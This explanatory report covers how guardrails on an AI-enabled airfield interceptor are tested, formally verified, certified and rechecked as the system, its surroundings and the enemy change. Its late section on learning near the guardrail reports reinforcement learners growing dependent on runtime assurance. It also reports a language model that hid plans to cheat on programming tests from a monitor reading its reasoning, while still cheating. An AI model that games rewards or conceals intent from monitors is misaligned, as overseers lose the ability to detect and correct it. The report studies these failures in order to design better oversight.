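A guardrail also has to work when other parts of the system fail, so testers cause faults on purpose, a method called fault injection. They might freeze the interceptor's camera image, shift its satellite navigation position by 100 metres, fill the monitor's memory, or restart the monitor mid-flight. Engineers write down the correct response beforehand. During a restart, for instance, the backup controller should fly the interceptor until the monitor is running again. Some runs should combine a fault with a wrong proposal from the AI, because that is when a broken guardrail can kill someone. The guidebook recommends keeping such cases in a set that testers rerun after each code change.

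Developers should never see the challenges that decide whether a guardrail passes. A guardrail that misses 1 per cent of challenges has about a 5 per cent chance of handling 299 without a miss. If developers try 20 equally poor versions on the same challenges, and the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Successive pictures from one flight are almost identical, so the withheld challenges should come from different days and aircraft than the ones developers see, and preferably from another airfield.

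### Mixing live flights with simulation

Testers cannot safely fly a crewed aeroplane into the path of an interceptor that might hit it. They can instead combine three kinds of participant: live (real people using real equipment), virtual (real people operating simulated equipment) and constructive (entirely simulated).

The real interceptor might fly over the sea while a pilot in a simulator flies the light aeroplane and a computer generates 20 hostile drones. Software inserts the simulated aircraft into the interceptor's data as if the radar had detected them. Because these tracks bypass the real radar and camera, testers also need to fly real light aircraft past the sensors while the interceptor stays locked in its launcher. Both trials would miss a fault that occurs only when a real aeroplane and the interceptor are in the air together, such as the radar merging the two into one track.

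The Department of Defense guidebook suggests starting with mostly simulated participants and adding live ones as the system matures. Engineers can also test the software on a substitute aircraft before risking the real one. The guidebook's examples run from a foam hobby aircraft to the X-62A.

A simulator needs its own validation against real flights that its builders did not use to adjust it. The guidebook advises comparing the variation in the results as well as the average. Suppose the simulator predicts that the interceptor passes a simulated aeroplane at an average distance of 62 metres with a standard deviation of 8, and 20 live flights give an average of 60 metres with a standard deviation of 16. The averages are close, but if the interceptor must stay at least 40 metres away and the distances follow a bell curve, the simulator predicts a violation in 0.3 per cent of encounters, while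 the live results imply about 11 per cent. Twenty flights are enough to reveal the problem, because the true standard deviation is very probably between 12 and 23 metres, well above the simulator's 8.

When live and simulated results conflict, the guidebook recommends repairing the simulator and rerunning the earlier tests. It also favours government-owned simulators, so that a developer does not control the evidence about its own product.

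A simulator is validated only for the use that testers checked. One that predicts the interceptor's turns well may still draw unrealistic pictures of microlights, which would make it suitable for testing the steering limits but not the classifier. Testers like to run simulations faster than real time, but this can reduce realism because some decision software works properly only at normal speed. A simulation that ignores the computer's delays also cannot test a guardrail whose limit depends on them.

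### How many challenges are enough

If a guardrail's true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent challenges without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, testers set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution, which is the 95 per cent upper bound, is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 challenges without a miss, for example, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below about 3 per cent.

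| Miss rate to rule out | Challenges needed with no miss | Challenges needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Before they start, testers must decide how many misses to allow. If they plan 299 challenges, see a miss and then extend the trial to 473, they give a poor guardrail a second chance to pass.

Even a good guardrail is also likely to fail a test that allows no misses. If its true miss rate is 1 in 200, half the permitted 1 in 100, it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 challenges without a miss. A trial planned with 473 challenges and one allowed miss raises this to about 32 per cent. To have a good chance of passing, developers therefore need a guardrail several times better than the requirement, or a longer trial that allows more misses.

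Testers should count false alarms separately, using launches that the guardrail ought to allow. If it blocks 50 of 1,000 such launches, the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3.7 to 6.5 per cent.

The formula assumes that each challenge gives new information, which is often untrue. If testers fly the same aeroplane down the same approach 299 times on one clear afternoon, they learn a lot about that approach and hardly anything about fog or microlights. A rough correction for repeated scenarios is

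*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

where *n*ₑ is the equivalent number of independent challenges, *m* is the number of repeats of each scenario, and ρ measures how alike the results within a scenario are, from 0 to 1. With 30 scenarios of ten flights each and ρ at 0.5, the 300 flights are worth about 55, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to about 5.5. If repeats always give the same result, as in a simulator with no random variation, ρ is 1 and the 300 flights are worth only 30.

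The Department of Defense guidebook also recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with earlier knowledge. If testers judge that their simulations are equivalent to 200 live challenges without a miss, they need only 99 more live challenges without a miss to rule out a miss rate above 1 per cent. But if the simulations were equivalent to only 20, the total is 119, which rules out only miss rates above 2.5 per cent. Testers should state the value they assumed so that others can repeat the calculation with a different one.

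### When the model and the guardrail fail together

A wrong launch requires the classifier to make an error and the guardrail to miss it. It is tempting to test each separately and multiply the failure rates. Suppose the classifier labels 1 per cent of crewed aircraft as drones, and the guardrail misses 5 per cent of challenges on average. Multiplying gives 0.05 per cent, or five wrong launches in 10,000 encounters. This is correct only if the two fail independently. The general formula is

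P(wrong launch) = P(classifier error) × P(guardrail miss, given a classifier error)

If the guardrail misses 40 per cent of the classifier's own errors, both fail in 0.4 per cent of cases and there are 40 wrong launches, eight times as many as predicted.

A guardrail's average miss rate can be much lower than its miss rate on the aircraft that the classifier mislabels. Suppose testers propose a forbidden launch for each of 10,000 crewed aircraft, and the guardrail misses 500. Its reported miss rate is 5 per cent, however those misses are distributed. If the classifier would have mislabelled 100 of the aircraft and the guardrail misses 40 of those, its miss rate on them is 40 per cent. The other 460 misses are among the 9,900 aircraft that the classifier labels correctly, for which it would never have proposed a launch.

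Such overlap is likely when both parts learn from the same examples. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) notes that recent monitors designed for machine-learning models all rely on the training data. If the training pictures include few microlights, the classifier may mislabel one and a monitor built from the same pictures may miss the error. The corridor rule should do better because it uses position, but a radar fault that corrupts both the position and the classifier's data could still cause the rule and the classifier to fail together.

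Testers need to measure the guardrail on errors that the classifier really makes, which are rare. To show that the guardrail misses fewer than one in ten of these errors, they need 29 errors and no misses. If the classifier gets 1 per cent of crewed aircraft wrong, testers will need about 2,900 crewed aircraft to find 29 errors. Recorded traffic can supply many of these aircraft without new flights.

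This kind of measurement differs from checking whether a monitor recognises unfamiliar inputs. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, note that a model may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. They distinguish three kinds of monitor: those that check operating conditions, those that look for inputs unlike the training data, and those that look for signs of failure in the model's own states or outputs. They applied this scheme to software that finds the runway in images taken during landing, and argue that the three kinds complement one another. Landing is a close civil parallel to the interceptor's task, but a test on images cannot show what a crew or an autopilot would do after a monitor rejects an image.

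Published flight tests of military guardrails are scarcer, and the F-16's ground-collision system remains the best example. Pilots deliberately created the danger in its roughly 1,600 test recoveries, and only the later rescues in service involved pilots' real mistakes. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the system contains no machine learning. The system's record therefore supports the idea of a trusted backup, but it does not measure how often a guardrail catches a learned model's errors.

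### What a proof can establish

Tests sample a system's behaviour, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds in every case of a stated model. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems recommends formal methods to complement physical tests. Formal methods suit a small monitor especially well.

One method is model checking, in which software explores every state a program can reach. If the interceptor's monitor has three modes and reads five yes-or-no signals, there are 3 × 2⁵ = 96 combinations, and a computer can follow every possible sequence in moments. It would find, for instance, any sequence in which the interceptor turns away on an abort command and resumes the attack three seconds later.

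Distances need a different argument, because they take infinitely many values. The earlier calculation of the 160-metre trigger distance becomes a proof if engineers treat each figure as a limit. The interceptor stops before crossing the terminal's boundary as long as the speed is at most 50 metres a second, the delay is at most 0.4 seconds, the deceleration is at least 10 metres per second squared and the position error is at most 15 metres.

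Writing the proof can expose a hidden assumption. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the interceptor can fly 5 metres past the threshold before the next check. Unless the 0.4 seconds already includes this wait, the proof fails and the threshold has to be 165 metres.

Testers must measure the longest delay, the weakest braking and the largest position error, on which the proof depends. On the earlier figures, about one position error in 740 exceeds 15 metres, and the proof does not cover those cases. Tests must also show that the finished program, running on the real processor, behaves like the model in the proof. Because the proof concerns only the terminal's boundary, it does not show that a microlight would be safe.

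Neural networks are harder to verify. Many consist of units that output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. Consider a tiny network that receives an aircraft's sideways drift *x*, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and outputs a steering correction *y*:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)
*h*₂ = max(0, −*x*)
*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can reach 1, so a simple bound gives *y* ≤ 2, which is too loose. The verifier then splits the inputs into two cases. *h*₂ is zero when *x* is positive or zero, and *h*₁ is zero when *x* is negative, so *y* is at most 1 in both cases. Together they cover every input, which proves that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

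Each such unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification tools avoid most of this work by calculating tighter bounds and splitting units into cases only when necessary. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, which combines these methods and runs on graphics processors, came first in this annual contest between verification tools. The rules allow up to six hours for each set of related problems, for example 100 problems of 3.6 minutes each.

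The difficulty of verification depends on the question as well as the network, so no single number of units marks the limit. The contest's problems include ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units each. Tools can prove properties of networks this size over wide ranges of position and speed. The contest also includes VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable numbers. For image classifiers, the usual question is much narrower, such as whether the label stays the same when the pixels of one picture change very slightly. The tools did not necessarily solve every problem in the contest, and Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

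Engineers may therefore be able to prove something useful about a small network that turns positions into steering corrections, but they cannot do so for the interceptor's classifier. They could prove that small changes to any of 1,000 pictures of light aircraft would not change the classifier's label, but that proof would not cover a different aeroplane or show that any of the labels was right.

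Even a finished proof depends on the tool that produced it. The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. Rounding can cause errors because many methods reason about exact numbers, but computers round them. Under earlier rules, judges could accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it, because they allowed counterexamples a small tolerance. The 2026 rules are stricter, but results very close to a limit can still depend on how a computer runs the network. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly tighter limit than they need, such as 1.4 instead of 1.5.

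### An assurance case for the interceptor

Whoever decides whether this evidence is enough can use an assurance case, a written argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. The case divides the main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with a test, a proof or a record. It also lists possible defeaters, facts that would undermine a claim.

Suppose the main claim is that, with ordinary traffic around the airfield, the interceptor will attack a crewed aircraft less than once in ten years. A short case might look like this:

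| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The guardrail blocks launches inside the landing corridor | 299 varied challenges from withheld data, with no miss | The challenges are more alike than testers think |
| It also blocks the classifier's own errors there | 29 real errors, all blocked | Future errors differ from those in the recordings |
| In flight, the interceptor stops or turns away before it reaches a limit | A proof, with measured delay, braking and position error | Jamming increases the position error |
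| Operators stop wrong launches that the guardrail allows | Challenges hidden in full-length shifts | A large attack leaves no time to check |
| Crewed aircraft at risk are inside the corridor (the weakest link) | A year of traffic records | A quarter of the wrong launches that the classifier proposes are outside it |

The last claim is false, given the figures above. The classifier proposes two wrong launches a month, and a quarter of them, or 60 in ten years, are outside the corridor. Operators would have to stop more than 98 per cent of those 60, including any during mass attacks.

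Better coverage would still not support the main claim. The other 180 wrong proposals in ten years are inside the corridor. Testers can conclude from 29 blocked errors only that the guardrail misses fewer than one in ten, so up to 18 wrong launches could still get through. To lower that limit below one, they would need to see the guardrail block about 540 of the classifier's own errors without a miss. The airfield supplies one and a half a month and would take 30 years to reach that number, so most would have to come from simulation or from recordings made elsewhere.

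Combining the claims also reduces confidence. If confidence in each of the five were 95 per cent, confidence that all five hold could be as low as 75 per cent. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, confidence in a whole case is difficult to calculate, especially where it depends on judgement.

The guidebook says that certification requires weaker evidence when a system has validated runtime assurance, because the case can focus on the limits instead of the AI. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers. Practitioners have objected to relying on it alone. One engineer interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) complained that safety had "moved from the model to the monitor", when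 it should come from both.

The interceptor example supports the engineer's view. The guidebook's reasoning works for the terminal, where the guardrail can enforce the whole limit. The interceptor's guardrail has no rule to enforce outside the corridor, so reducing wrong launches there requires a better classifier or a broader rule.

### Certification for limited tasks

If the evidence doesn't support the main claim, the developers can make a narrower one. Task-based certification approves a system for specific tasks in specific conditions and adds others as evidence accumulates, much as trainers qualify a human operator step by step. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends withholding approval for any task where the system has not yet proved trustworthy enough. On the evidence above, the interceptor might receive these decisions:

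- With the airfield and the surrounding airspace closed to other traffic, it may launch under an operator's supervision.
- With crewed aircraft in the landing corridor only, it may launch after an operator approves each attack.
- With ordinary traffic, it may not launch.

Closing the airspace removes most of the aircraft that the weakest claim was about. The case then depends on the closure, so testers should find out how often light aircraft stray into closed airspace and whether the radar detects them. Engineers should also build the certificate's conditions into a guardrail, such as an interlock that prevents a launch until the control tower confirms the closure, because a hurried crew can overlook conditions that are only rules of use.

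Each task needs its own evidence. If testers divide 299 challenges equally among three tasks, each gets about 100, and a test with no misses rules out only miss rates above about 3 per cent for that task. Some evidence, such as the braking measurements, carries over between tasks because the brakes work the same way whether or not the airspace is closed.

Someone also has to decide how low the miss rate must be for each task. The guidebook suggests using human performance as a baseline where a suitable standard exists. The airfield could give its gun crews the same simulated challenges and count how often they fire at a crewed aircraft. If they do so in 2 per cent of cases, the upper bound on the miss rate must be below 2 per cent to show that the interceptor is safer. The comparison is fair only if the crews get the information and the time they would have in a real attack.

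Limited certificates are hardest to respect in an emergency. If hostile drones arrive while transport aircraft are flying out the wounded, the commander will know from the certificate that nobody has shown the interceptor to be safe with those aircraft in the air, but will still have to decide whether to use it.

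## Verifying guardrails on systems that change in operation

A certificate covers the interceptor and airfield as they were during testing, and both begin to change soon afterwards. The model may learn during use, developers may release an update, the surroundings may change, and the enemy may adapt. Each change undermines different evidence, and the surroundings and the enemy can change even when the software does not.

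### Which changes happen in service today

Online learning changes a model while it is in use. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems calls it dynamic learning and describes the difficulties it creates for testers as not yet widespread. A Pentagon official said in June 2026 that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV, so an American weapon that relearns its targets in the field is probably still hypothetical. However, in the 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that adjusted itself in the air to compensate for simulated damage. Software limited the commands the network could give, and the pilot could switch it off.

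The other three kinds of change are already common. The Air Force is upgrading even the F-16's ground-collision system, which contains no machine learning, and suppliers replace language models every few months.

An airfield's surroundings change with the seasons, or when a flying club buys microlights or a contractor builds a hangar. People also find new uses for weapons. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed to hit fixed targets such as buildings, which crews learned to drop on moving vehicles. A person was there to judge whether the new tactic worked. When commanders use an autonomous weapon in a new way, testers have to supply more of that judgement.

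The war in Ukraine shows how quickly opponents adapt. When jamming cut the radio links to small drones, both sides began flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the signals instead. A guardrail that treated radio emissions as evidence of a drone would have lost that evidence within months, even though its software had not changed.

### Why a pass expires

Test results for a system that learns in use describe only how it behaved when it was tested. The guidebook gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely perceptible. The vehicle would score as well as before on a paved test track, but it might now refuse to cross a ploughed field or a dirt road.

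New learning can also erase old learning, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The arithmetic is easiest to see in a very simple learner that keeps a running average and gives each new track a weight of one in 10,000. After *n* tracks, the share of the average that still comes from its original training is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

At 10,000 tracks a month, that share falls to 37 per cent after one month and 5 per cent after three. If no microlight flies all winter, the learner gets no new examples to refresh what it learned about them. Neural networks forget less evenly than this, but researchers have observed the effect in them since the late 1980s. According to the guidebook, the danger is greater when everyday use leaves out rare but very important situations. A light aircraft with a dead transponder is one such situation.

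Even a genuine improvement can make an old result misleading. The interceptor's classifier proposes two wrong launches a month, a quarter of them outside the landing corridor. With a 1 per cent miss rate inside the corridor, about 0.515 wrong launches a month get past the guardrail. Suppose an update halves the classifier's mistakes to one a month, but nine in ten of the remaining ones are outside the corridor. The number that get through is then

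1 × (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9) = 0.901

After the update, the classifier makes half as many mistakes, but wrong launches at the airfield rise by 75 per cent. Testers who checked only the classifier's accuracy would have approved the update.

A test result can become out of date even if the system is not updated, because the conditions it operates in can change. In an earlier example, a guardrail missed 10 per cent of microlights and 0.5 per cent of other crewed aircraft. Its overall miss rate was about 0.7 per cent when microlights made up 2 per cent of crewed traffic. If they make up 20 per cent in summer, the overall rate rises to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 2.4 per cent.

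### Guarantees that survive a new controller

Some evidence remains valid after these changes. The proof for the interceptor's closed-area limit covers every command that the planning software could give. It assumes limits on the interceptor's speed, braking and position error and on the guardrail's delay, but nothing about the planning software. The 160-metre trigger distance therefore remains valid even if developers replace that software or let it learn every night.

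The proof holds only while its four assumptions do, and a software change can break them indirectly. If the new planner shares a processor with the monitor and slows the guardrail's response from 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, the interceptor travels another 10 metres before braking, and the trigger distance must increase from 160 to 170 metres. A heavier camera that cuts the deceleration from 10 to 9 metres per second squared raises the original 160 metres to 174. The switch must also sit between the learning component and the motors. If the learning component adjusts the motor controls themselves, it can change how hard the interceptor brakes, and the proof no longer applies.

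These assumptions are fairly easy to recheck. Every flight log contains the delay and the braking, so engineers can compare them with the limits and investigate as soon as either value comes close. They also need to check the map whenever someone extends the terminal.

The check that protects crewed aircraft by identifying them has no such guarantee. Its miss rate is an average:

*m* = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + …

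Here each *w* is the share of challenges of one kind, such as microlights at dusk, and the *m* beside it is the miss rate for that kind. An update to a learned check changes the individual miss rates, and drift in the surroundings changes the shares. An enemy who can choose which kind of challenge arises can raise the overall miss rate from the average to the worst individual rate. Testers therefore have to measure *m* again after any of these changes, because a proof about the guardrail's code cannot replace the measurement.

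The corridor rule relies on both kinds of evidence. Engineers can prove that it blocks every launch at an object whose measured position is inside the corridor, and the proof still holds if the classifier is replaced. But the estimate that three-quarters of wrong launches would occur there comes from measurement, as does the rule's false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable launches it blocks. If one hostile drone in 20 uses the corridor, that rate is 5 per cent. Once the enemy notices, every drone may come that way, and the rate could approach 100 per cent even though the proof still holds. Commanders would then face heavy pressure to relax the rule, which would endanger the pilots it protects.

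### Learning at the guardrail's edge

Learning can also change how often the system relies on its guardrail. Suppose developers train the planning software with reinforcement learning, reward it for reaching drones quickly, and leave the closed-area limit switched on during training. The fastest route to many drones runs close to the terminal. Whenever the software goes too close, the backup controller takes over and prevents harm. Unless the takeover reduces the software's reward, training does not discourage it from going too close again.

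The resulting risk can be large even if the guardrail is no less reliable than before. At the highest permitted speed and the weakest permitted braking, the limit fails when the position error exceeds 15 metres, which happens about once in 740 activations. A cautious planner that triggers the backup on one flight in 100 would therefore cross the terminal's boundary about once in 74,000 flights, while a planner that has learned to fly along the edge and triggers the backup on every second flight would cross it about once in 1,480 flights.

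Nathaniel Hamilton, Kyle Dunlap and colleagues looked for this kind of dependence in a 2022 study. They trained reinforcement learners, some with runtime assurance and some without, on simulated tasks that included balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft. In some runs, the learner lost reward whenever the runtime assurance stepped in. The researchers then tested the learners with runtime assurance switched off. Some that had trained with it had come to depend on it and behaved unsafely. This happened more often with algorithms that learn only from their own most recent behaviour. The tasks were much simpler than air defence, and not every learner became dependent, so the study shows that the risk exists but gives little idea how common it would be on a real weapon.

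The obvious remedy is to penalise the learner each time the guardrail activates. This suits a limit on distance, because the learner can avoid the penalty only by staying further away. It is riskier when the guardrail is a learned model, because the learner may find forbidden actions that the guardrail fails to recognise.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed something similar in 2025. They trained a language model on programming tasks while a second model read its written reasoning and flagged plans to cheat on the tests. When they penalised the flagged reasoning, the first model learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning but often still cheated. Planning software for an interceptor is very different from a language model, but the experiment is a good reason not to train a system against the same learned guardrail that must later catch its errors. Developers could train against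 one guardrail and reserve another, built differently, for service.

To check whether the planner has come to depend on the guardrail, testers can switch the guardrail off in simulation and count how often each new version crosses a limit. In service, they can count the flights on which the guardrail activates. If that rises from one flight in 100 to one in 20, the planner has changed its behaviour, even if no interceptor has yet crossed a boundary.

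### Guardrails that recalibrate themselves

Instead of waiting for a retest, engineers can let the guardrail adjust its own threshold. The best-known method extends conformal prediction, in which the classifier returns a set of possible labels with a stated error rate. The ordinary guarantee fails when new tracks differ from the calibration data. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference, that corrects itself after every case:

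α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − *eₜ*)

The target error rate is α, and α*ₜ* is the guardrail's error-rate setting for track *t*. The error *eₜ* is 1 if the set left out the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how fast the guardrail reacts. With a target of 10 per cent, γ at 0.01 and a current setting of 0.100, an error lowers the setting to 0.091, which makes the next sets larger and more cautious. A correct set would instead raise it to 0.101.

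Gibbs and Candès proved that over *T* tracks the actual error rate differs from the target by at most

[max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] / (γ*T*)

With these figures and a starting value of 0.1, the bound is 91/*T*, so over 9,100 tracks the error rate will be between 9 and 11 per cent. The proof needs no assumption about where the tracks come from, so the bound would hold even if an enemy chose every one of them.

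The guarantee covers the long-run average, not the next aircraft. The airfield takes about four weeks to collect 9,100 tracks. If engineers apply the method to crewed aircraft alone, to protect them as a group, collecting that many would take two and a half years at 300 a month. Errors can also cluster. Starting from a setting of 0.1, the guardrail could get 12 tracks in a row wrong before the setting fell below zero and the sets began to include every label. A useless guardrail could also meet the guarantee by returning every label for nine tracks in ten and no label for the tenth.

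A run of easy cases loosens the guardrail. After 100 correct sets the setting has doubled to 0.2, and an enemy could cause this by sending drones that the classifier recognises easily. Engineers can prevent it by letting the setting fall below the tested value but never rise above it. The ceiling on the long-run error rate still holds. The only drawback is that the rate may fall below the target, which means some unnecessary referrals to the operator.

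The method also needs the true label after each track. If the interceptor holds fire and the object flies away, nobody may find out what it was. The aircraft that are easiest to identify afterwards have working transponders, so a guardrail that learns from them may become well calibrated for the aircraft least at risk. Adaptive calibration is therefore better suited to setting how many tracks go to the operator than to enforcing a rule that the interceptor must never break.

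### Remedies and what they cost

Engineers have several other ways to deal with change, and most systems would need more than one.

| Remedy | Change it suits best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model in the field | Online learning | The enemy can study behaviour that stays the same |
| Approve bounds on change in advance | Developers' updates | Someone has to predict which changes will be useful |
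| Run regression tests at each update | Developers' updates | A steady supply of labelled cases, and delay |
| Release in stages | Developers' updates | Most airfields wait for improvements |
| Set alarms for drift | Surroundings and enemy tactics | Someone has to establish what really happened |
| Withdraw a version automatically | Sudden faults | The airfield may lose its defence during an attack |

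Freezing the model before approval is the simplest approach, and European civil aviation relies on it. The March 2024 guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency covers only models that have finished learning before approval and stay fixed afterwards. It excludes online learning, which the agency had earlier described as incompatible with existing certification processes. The agency has no authority over weapons, but an air force could do the same by collecting data in the field, retraining on the ground, and testing each new version before release.

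The argument against freezing is stronger in war than in civil aviation, because an enemy studies a system's weaknesses. The guidebook notes that a trustworthy system that learned in use could have significant advantages over one that responds predictably to the enemy, and it lists failing to use such learning as a possible risk. On the present evidence, freezing still seems right for anything that decides what to attack. Learning in use is easier to justify when it only improves how the interceptor flies and a closed-area limit still applies.

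Approving bounds in advance allows faster updates. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices under a power Congress wrote into law in 2022, and it issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a plan in which it describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

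A plan for the interceptor might let developers retrain the classifier on pictures of new drones, provided that nobody alters the guardrail and the classifier labels no more crewed aircraft as drones than the version that officials approved did. Testers should always compare with that approved version. If each version may instead be 0.1 percentage points worse than the previous one, 20 updates could add two points. The medical model is also limited because nobody can describe an enemy's next tactic in advance.

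Regression tests repeat earlier tests to check whether an update has broken something that used to work. They are necessary even when developers retrain a model on the same data, because training is partly random and two runs can produce different models. The Department of Defense's AI testing manual, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), makes this point and requires test plans to state when, how and how often developers train a model and which retests must follow. According to MeriTalk, software rules in force since September 2026 also require teams to record the AI models, versions and significant data sets they used to generate or test code. Without such records, testers cannot tell which results belong to which version.

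Ruling out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 challenges without a miss, so a full retest after every weekly update would take 155,740 challenges a year. A simulator that runs 5,000 an hour could do them all in 31 hours. But if the challenges were hidden in the crew's ordinary shifts, at three a shift and three shifts a day, one set of 2,995 would take 11 months. Developers would have sent almost 50 more versions by then.

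Weekly testing also produces more wrong verdicts. A guardrail ten times better than required would fail about 13 of the 52 tests in a year. If every version that year missed exactly 1 challenge in 1,000, there would be a 93 per cent chance that at least one version passed.

Differential testing, one of the techniques the manual lists, saves some of the work. Testers run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 recorded tracks and examine only those on which the two disagree. If there are 40, a person can review them in an afternoon. The comparison cannot reveal errors that both versions make, so a full test is still needed.

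In a staged release, the new version first runs in the background, where it proposes launches that nobody carries out. If it makes two wrong proposals a month at each airfield, collecting 29 of the classifier's errors would take more than a year at one airfield but about two weeks across thirty. However, the results from thirty airfields would average over 30 different mixes of traffic, and testers cannot learn how a crew or an enemy would respond to the new version while it controls nothing.

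Drift alarms detect change between tests, and an alarm on inputs does so quickly. For example, if the share of tracks that the guardrail flags as unfamiliar rises from 5 to 6 per cent in a month with 10,000 tracks, the rise is more than four times the usual sampling error. However, more unfamiliar inputs do not necessarily mean more mistakes.

An alarm based on the mistakes themselves would be more useful but slow. If the classifier normally proposes two wrong launches a month, an alarm set to sound at six or more in a month would give one false alarm in about five years. If the true rate doubled to four, the alarm would take nearly five months on average to sound, and the classifier would propose almost 19 wrong launches in that time. The alarm also counts only the mistakes that someone has recognised.

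After an alarm, the system can withdraw the new version automatically. The manual directs testers to support such measures, including automated disengagement and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. If the model learns in use, the earlier version has to include a saved copy of what the model had learned by then, or the fault will return. The earlier version may also be unable to recognise the drones that prompted the update. An enemy who knew what set off the alarm could trigger it deliberately to disarm the airfield.

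The airfield should control the switch itself, because under the presidential memorandum of June 2026, a supplier that found a dangerous fault might need government approval to withdraw its product.

For testing after deployment, the guidebook recommends constant monitoring, regular trials in realistic scenarios, and teams that try to make the fielded system fail. It lists the drawbacks as the need for staff and equipment, interruptions to operations, and the risk of exposing sensitive data. Its main reason for testing despite these drawbacks is that many of the most serious failures are too rare to appear before deployment.

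### When a changed weapon needs a new review

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has separate rules for testing a changed weapon and for having senior officials review it, and the testing rules cover more changes. After the first round of operational testing, any further change must undergo appropriate verification and testing to ensure that it has not weakened critical safety features. Testers must look for new operating states, such as a mode in which an interceptor circles and waits for a target. Each new state then gets its own tests, as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs. If the ways the weapon moves between states change, the whole system may need another operational test.

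Fewer changes require a new senior review. A modified version of a weapon that has already passed senior review needs another if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval does not cover it. The new review has the same two stages as the first, and the deputy secretary can waive it on the same grounds.

The directive doesn't specify how large a difference has to be to require a new review. An online learner that changes slightly every day might never change enough on any one day to require one, even if after a year it has little in common with the weapon that officials approved. Because the clause concerns modified weapons, it is also unclear whether an unmodified one needs a new review when the enemy changes tactics.

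The interceptor probably never had a senior review, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend installations against equipment. It would still be exempt with a better classifier. It would lose the exemption and need approval if, for example, engineers removed the operator's ability to call it off, or a commander used it against the people who launch the drones. Commanders are responsible for preventing such uses without approval. Acquisition officials should record why a weapon is exempt before development and again before it enters service, but the directive sets no later date for checking whether the reasons still apply.

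Before approving a weapon for service, the senior reviewers must verify that someone is monitoring changes in its environment, data and use. The exemption also removes this check, though the directive still requires the military service that owns the weapon to arrange monitoring.

Hegseth's counter-drone order of September 2026 makes repeat reviews less likely. Once a service has reviewed a weapon's safety, it may repeat the review for the same configuration and use only if a material change has introduced a new risk, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. A retrained classifier is arguably a new configuration. But if microlights become common at an airfield, the system, configuration and use case stay the same, so an official who wanted a new review would have to argue that the change in traffic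 was material.

ExecutiveGov reports that, under the same order, approvers must use results from other parts of the government when commanders face the same threat. Reusing results makes sense for the interceptor's stopping distance, which varies little between sites, but a miss rate from a base with no light aircraft is a poor guide to the rate at an airfield with a flying club. Officials also have a reason not to ask for more tests. Vincent reports that they must record any delay or denial of a counter-drone request as a "risk of inaction". ExecutiveGov adds that commanders should weigh that risk alongside the risk of using the weapon, which allows for caution if someone has current figures for both risks.

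It is much less clear who would have those figures. Under the directive, the owning service arranges the monitoring with the under secretary for research and engineering and the test director, whose office has lost about half its staff. Some project officials told the Government Accountability Office that they did not know whether anyone would do the monitoring. The developer knows when the software changes but may never hear about the flying club. The crew sees the traffic, but any one operator may see a wrong proposal only a few times a year.

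If the log shows that operators stopped four wrong launches last month instead of the usual two, the cause may be an update, the summer traffic, a new enemy tactic or chance, which produces four or more in about one month in seven. Someone has to decide whether to keep the interceptor in service while testers investigate, and the directive does not assign that decision to anyone.
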